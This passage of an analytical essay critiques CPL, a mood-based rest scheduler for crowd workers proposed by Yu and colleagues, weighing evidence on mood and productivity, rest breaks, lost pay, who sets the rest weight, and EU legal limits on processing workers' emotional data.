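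*Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity* (Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues, 2022) found that good mood made call-centre workers less productive. The study covered 2,720 workers at nine American call centres belonging to one retailer, and used rain and the previous day's result for a local sports team as sources of changes in mood. A one-point improvement in mood on a five-point scale reduced calls per hour by 0.9 to 1.3, depending on the method, from an average of about 7. Workers spent more time off the phone and unavailable, but their calls didn't get longer.

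The drop seems to depend on how workers are paid. It was largest among those on fixed pay, and Coviello and colleagues found that the effect turned positive for those whose pay depended mostly on performance. They warn against relying on that last result, because people who perform well also end up with more variable pay. If it holds, the effect on crowd workers who earn by the task may be closer to positive.

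Coviello and his co-authors suggest that pay also explains why their result differs from the one at British Telecom, where performance bonuses were common. Bellet and colleagues write that salary made up most of the pay there and that the bonuses changed slowly, so it is unclear whether pay explains the difference. The two studies' results differ even for calls per hour, which rose with happiness at British Telecom.

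The American result also casts doubt on the structure of CPL's model. In the model, the scheduler sets effort, and mood only determines how much that effort produces. In the retailer's call centres, however, mood changed how much people worked. A cheerful worker on fixed pay might take a longer break when the scheduler recommends full effort.

The simulation also makes waiting unusually rewarding, because it gives workers a new random mood in each slot. A worker at mood 0.1 has a 99% chance of a better mood in at least one of the next two slots. Yu and colleagues chose random moods so that no rule could gain by predicting them, which is a sensible way to compare rules. But real bad moods can last all day. If a slot is an hour long, a worker who waits for a better mood may still be waiting when the three-slot deadline passes.

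### The test that the authors planned

Yu and colleagues planned to try CPL on a crowdsourcing platform with a wider range of users. They wanted to study how different patterns of behaviour affect CPL, and whether explaining its recommendations would make workers trust them.

Such a test could start by estimating s for the platform's own tasks. The platform could ask workers about their mood at random times and record what they complete in the next hour. It would have to interpret the correlation cautiously, because a productive hour can itself improve someone's mood. Coviello and colleagues saw signs of this when they found that mood rose with productivity only when workers attributed it to their jobs.

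A stronger design would give one group CPL's schedule and another group the same amount of rest at random times. Comparing CPL only with uninterrupted work would not separate the benefit of rest from the benefit of its timing. If both groups completed the same number of tasks, the platform could drop the mood reports and let people choose their own breaks.

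## Whether the scheduler protects workers' wellbeing

Yu and colleagues make the ethical case for CPL in a few lines. Step by step, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Ethically aligned AI should put people's wellbeing first.
2. Rest is good for workers' wellbeing.
3. CPL recommends rest.
4. The people involved can influence the recommendations, operators through the rest weight φ and workers through their reported mood.
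5. So CPL is ethically aligned.

CPL certainly recommends rest. The other steps need more support than the paper gives them.

### What the IEEE guidelines ask for

The demand to put wellbeing first comes from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of guidelines from IEEE, the professional association for electrical and electronics engineers. Yu and colleagues cite the guidelines as a whole but don't discuss the individual recommendations, several of which are directly relevant to CPL.

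IEEE's *Executive Summary* of the second version already listed a wellbeing metrics standard among the association's projects. IEEE approved that standard, IEEE 7010, in March 2020. It explains how to use scientifically valid indices of wellbeing to measure AI's effect on people, and it relies on engagement with stakeholders. The CPL simulation measured effort, expired tasks and completed tasks. It had to use saved effort as a proxy for wellbeing because simulated workers have no wellbeing to measure.

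Yu and colleagues presented CPL more than a year before the standard existed. *Ethically Aligned Design* reached its first full edition only in March 2019, according to *IEEE 7010* (2020), an article by members of the group that wrote the standard. They add that little was known about how to build wellbeing measurement into organisations. These circumstances excuse the lack of a formal assessment, but Yu and colleagues could have asked some crowd workers whether they would want such a schedule without waiting for a standard.

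### A weight that a backlog can override

CPL gives saved effort a weight, the rest weight φ, but a large enough backlog outweighs it. Even at a φ of 100, the highest value in the simulation, CPL still recommends work to someone with a maximum productivity of 10 and a mood of 0.2 once backlog and counter add up to more than 50. A rule that puts wellbeing first might instead be a constraint, such as "no more than six hours without a break", which forbids certain schedules however much output is lost.

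The paper's formal constraints keep effort between zero and full, and tasks completed between zero and the worker's maximum, but neither limits how long someone works. Suppose a worker has a maximum of 10, a steady mood of 0.5 and 15 tasks waiting. Suppose also that φ is 50, the counter is at zero, and five new tasks arrive in every slot. The index is −25, so CPL recommends full effort. The worker completes five tasks and five more arrive, so the next slot is the same. No task misses the simulation's three-slot deadline, and CPL never recommends a break, even in the twentieth hour if each slot were an hour long.

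Yu and colleagues could reply that nobody's mood stays at 0.5 for twenty hours, since tired people feel worse, and that a lower mood report would trigger a rest. They would be partly right. If the worker's mood drops to 0.3 and stays there, the index rises to 5 and CPL recommends a break. But the break adds 10 to the counter, and CPL then recommends full effort for the next three slots. If tasks keep arriving at the same rate and expired ones leave the backlog, the worker gets two rests in every nine slots.

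The counter makes workers compensate for rest with later work, but CPL has no counter that gives them rest after long effort. Such a counter would fit the method easily. It could grow with effort and shrink by a fixed amount in each slot, and the scheduler could treat it as another queue to keep short. The same derivation that produced the index would then add the new counter to φ, so the effective rest weight would rise the longer someone had worked, although a big enough backlog could still override it.

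A fixed limit on work applies regardless of the backlog. Blasche, Wendsche and colleagues (2021) note in *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* that Austria's working-time law requires breaks totalling 30 minutes on days with more than six hours of work. Software at Meituan, the Chinese delivery company, logs couriers out after 12 hours of work in a day. Such a limit takes no account of a worker's mood or income, and a courier who needs to earn more may switch to a rival app.

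Yu and colleagues object that caps can waste productive periods, which is a reason to set the limit carefully. But a platform could combine a cap with CPL by checking the limit first and using CPL to schedule the hours below it.

Workers can also plan around a fixed limit. *Algorithmic management and human-centered task design* (Röttgen, Herbig and colleagues, 2024) lists predictability among the features of work that matter for health. CPL schedules one time slot at a time and can't forecast mood, so workers can't know in the morning when their afternoon break will come.

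Legal limits on work don't guarantee that workers rest. Blasche and colleagues surveyed 324 nurses and clerical staff at Vienna's General Hospital, all covered by the same law. The nurses took lunch breaks less often than the clerical staff, took fewer breaks per hour and felt less in control of when they could stop. Their intention to take breaks was also less closely related to how many they took. The survey collected data at only one point in time, and attitudes, norms, control and intention together explained only 11% of the variation in break-taking. Still, it suggests that a recommendation to rest, like a right to rest, mainly helps workers who are free to act on it.

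### What breaks do for people

There is decent evidence that rest is good for workers, at least for short breaks. Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues (2022), in *Give me a break!*, pooled experiments on breaks of ten minutes or less, with 22 samples and 2,335 people. Breaks raised vigour by 0.36 standard deviations and reduced fatigue by 0.35. With effects of that size, a typical person who took a break would do better on either measure than about 64% of the comparison group.

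Performance rose by 0.16 standard deviations overall, which was not statistically significant. It did improve significantly on less demanding mental tasks, which is encouraging for crowd work such as image labelling. Longer breaks were associated with larger gains, and Albulescu and colleagues suggest that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from very draining work.

Only two of the studies followed people up later, so the analysis can't show whether the effects measured after a break add up over weeks. It also doesn't test CPL's specific idea of resting when mood is low. The comparison groups had either no break or some other interruption, so the experiments support taking breaks more than timing them by mood. If breaks help at most times of day, workers might get much of the benefit by using a simple timer.

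For evidence on crowd workers, Yu and colleagues cite a 2015 paper on "micro-diversions" by Dai and three co-authors. They report that it found short breaks significantly improved motivation with no loss of quality. This fits the later meta-analysis, but motivation can improve without wellbeing improving, because a diversion that makes dull work bearable may keep someone at it for longer.

Albulescu and colleagues note that people at work may feel pressure to carry on so as not to look lazy. CPL might relieve that worry in a way that a timer wouldn't, because the platform itself would recommend the break. The Vienna survey is only weak support for this. What supervisors and colleagues wanted had no detectable effect on how often the hospital's staff took breaks, although those staff had a legal right to breaks that many crowd workers lack.

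### Effort saved, and money lost

In these experiments, breaks help because people recover. Röttgen and colleagues make the general point that demanding work uses up mental and physical resources, which people must then restore to stay well. CPL's model includes neither this depletion nor the recovery, so "wellbeing" in the model means effort not spent. A worker who has just started and one who has worked for ten hours get the same recommendation if their mood, speed, backlog and counter match.

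That measure gives odd results, because a worker who never receives a task spends no effort and so scores best. Some workers could plausibly be left without tasks, since Yu and colleagues report that at low loads SMVM sends most tasks to people with good reputations. The paper averages effort across all 5,547 workers, so those left without work lower the figure.

Those workers also earn nothing. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidance on AI, includes financial wellbeing among its six pillars of workforce wellbeing, along with human rights, physical, intellectual and emotional wellbeing, and purpose and meaning. CPL has no variable for pay, although many crowd workers are paid by the task.

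Based on the simulation's averages, workers under CPL would earn roughly 11% less in total than workers under Max Effort if every task paid the same. At the setting that most favoured rest, they would earn roughly 22% less. The worker in the earlier example, whose mood stayed at 0.3, would finish 21 tasks in nine slots instead of 27, also a 22% loss.

The best reply is that the workers also spent 31% less effort, so their pay per unit of effort rose by about 29%. Many people would accept less income for less effort, particularly if they could use the free time as they liked. The trade is less attractive to someone who has to stay near the phone for the next recommendation, and even less attractive to someone with rent due. Workers who fill the free time with jobs from another platform keep their income but don't get to rest.

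Platforms could pay workers for recommended breaks, though the paper doesn't consider this. Paid breaks might not cost much per hour, since the scheduler recommends them when workers would produce little. But having to pay for them would give platforms a reason to choose a lower φ.

### Who sets the rest weight

The paper is inconsistent about who controls φ. Yu and colleagues first say that operators set it to express their own preference about how to use the workforce. In the results, however, they say a φ of 100 indicates "that workers place very high emphasis on rest". The formulas use a single φ for everyone, which fits the first description.

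That leaves mood as the worker's only input. Yu and colleagues list it under "personal preference", but a mood isn't a preference. Someone in low spirits may still want to work because they need the money, and someone in a good mood who wants to collect a child from school has no way of telling CPL so. They could report a bad mood, but Yu and colleagues treat a false report as gaming the system. If the schedule is only advice, the worker can leave anyway, but then CPL's recommendations to rest can be ignored too.

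A single φ also gives fast workers less protection, because their mood threshold is lower. With the same backlog and counter, the threshold CPL uses for someone twice as fast is half as high. This makes sense for output, but an hour's work in a bad mood is presumably just as unpleasant for a fast worker as for a slow one.

Letting each worker choose their own φ would fix a good part of this. CPL already calculates the index separately for each person, so the change needs no new mathematics. The operator would have less control over deadlines and might want to cap φ. It might also want to send fewer tasks to workers who chose a high value, who would then lose income for preferring more rest.

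Individual settings would also fit the evidence that people want different things from a schedule. At the same conference two years later, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues presented a way for workers to define wellbeing for themselves. They asked 25 shift workers to compare and rank working conditions, then used the answers to build a model of each person's preferences. The workers' preferences varied widely, but their ideas about fair scheduling were more alike. CPL instead uses a definition of wellbeing that its designers chose.

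Workers' reactions to being managed by software also vary. Zha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and gig workers' workplace wellbeing*, surveyed 389 food delivery workers in China. Workers who reported more algorithmic management were more likely to see it both as a challenge they could rise to, which was associated with higher wellbeing, and as a threat, which was associated with lower wellbeing. Among more resilient workers, the link between algorithmic management and seeing it as a challenge was stronger, but the link with seeing it as a threat was not significantly weaker. The survey can't establish cause, but it gives platforms little reason to rely on workers' resilience to make up for a threatening design.

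Gig workers often choose when to log in, even where the platform dictates much of the rest of their work, according to *The algorithmic management paradox* (Lu, 2026), a review of 41 sources. CPL would extend software management to the choice of when to work, where these workers have the most freedom. Lu proposes, for others to test, that algorithmic management is most likely to sustain good performance when workers keep real discretion over methods and decisions, when monitoring helps them improve instead of punishing them, and when they can appeal decisions to a human. CPL could meet these conditions if its advice stayed optional, but Yu and Miao's paper describes no way to challenge a recommendation.

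Yu and colleagues describe CPL as "nudging" workers to be lazy at the right moments. The IEEE guidelines they cite give advice on nudges in *Affective Computing*, the chapter on systems that respond to or influence emotion. The committee behind the chapter recommends that people opt in with explicit consent and that designers be open about who is meant to benefit. It also says users should be able to tell a nudge for their own good from one that exploits an imbalance of power, such as for commercial purposes.

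That would be hard with CPL, because the index combines the platform's interest in output with the worker's interest in rest. A worker who sees "do four tasks now" can't tell which interest produced the recommendation. But the formula is simple enough to explain, and the app could show the current mood threshold and how much of it comes from waiting tasks or earlier breaks.

European law may give workers another way to contribute. The EU's Working Time Directive contains a general principle of adapting work to the worker. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *The ‘Humanisation of Work’ Principle*, Helme (2025) argues that this principle requires employers to organise work to fit human needs, with input from workers. A scheduler that responds to mood adapts work to the worker in a sense, but on Helme's reading workers should have a say in how it adapts. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet interpreted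 the principle.

### Mood data and European law

The IEEE chapter also warns about reading mood from workers' faces, the paper's alternative to self-reports. Facial expressions may not mean the same thing in every culture, and software trained in one may fail in another. If the software misclassified a group's neutral expression as unhappy, CPL would give members of that group more rest, and those paid by the task would probably earn less money.

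Facial analysis for this purpose is probably illegal in the European Union. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A carmaker might invoke safety for a system that watches drivers, but a platform would struggle to do so for a system that predicts when workers will be most productive. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude general monitoring of stress at work from the exceptions.

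That ban doesn't cover self-reports, because the worker states the mood and no software infers it. But the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, forbids digital labour platforms from processing data on a person's emotional or psychological state through automated monitoring or decision-making systems. The rule covers self-employed people as well as employees, with no exception for those who agree to share the data. A mood score that feeds CPL's index seems clearly covered, even if the worker entered it willingly.

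The directive therefore seems to bar the kind of platform Yu and colleagues had in mind from using CPL's main input. An ordinary employer that the directive doesn't cover could still ask for self-reports, subject to data protection law. Under that law, an employee's consent often carries little legal weight because it is hard to refuse an employer.

The AI Act treats fatigue, unlike mood, as a physical state, so a system that detects it in drivers or pilots falls outside the definition of emotion recognition. A platform could also estimate fatigue without sensors or questions by using the hours a person has worked, which it normally records.
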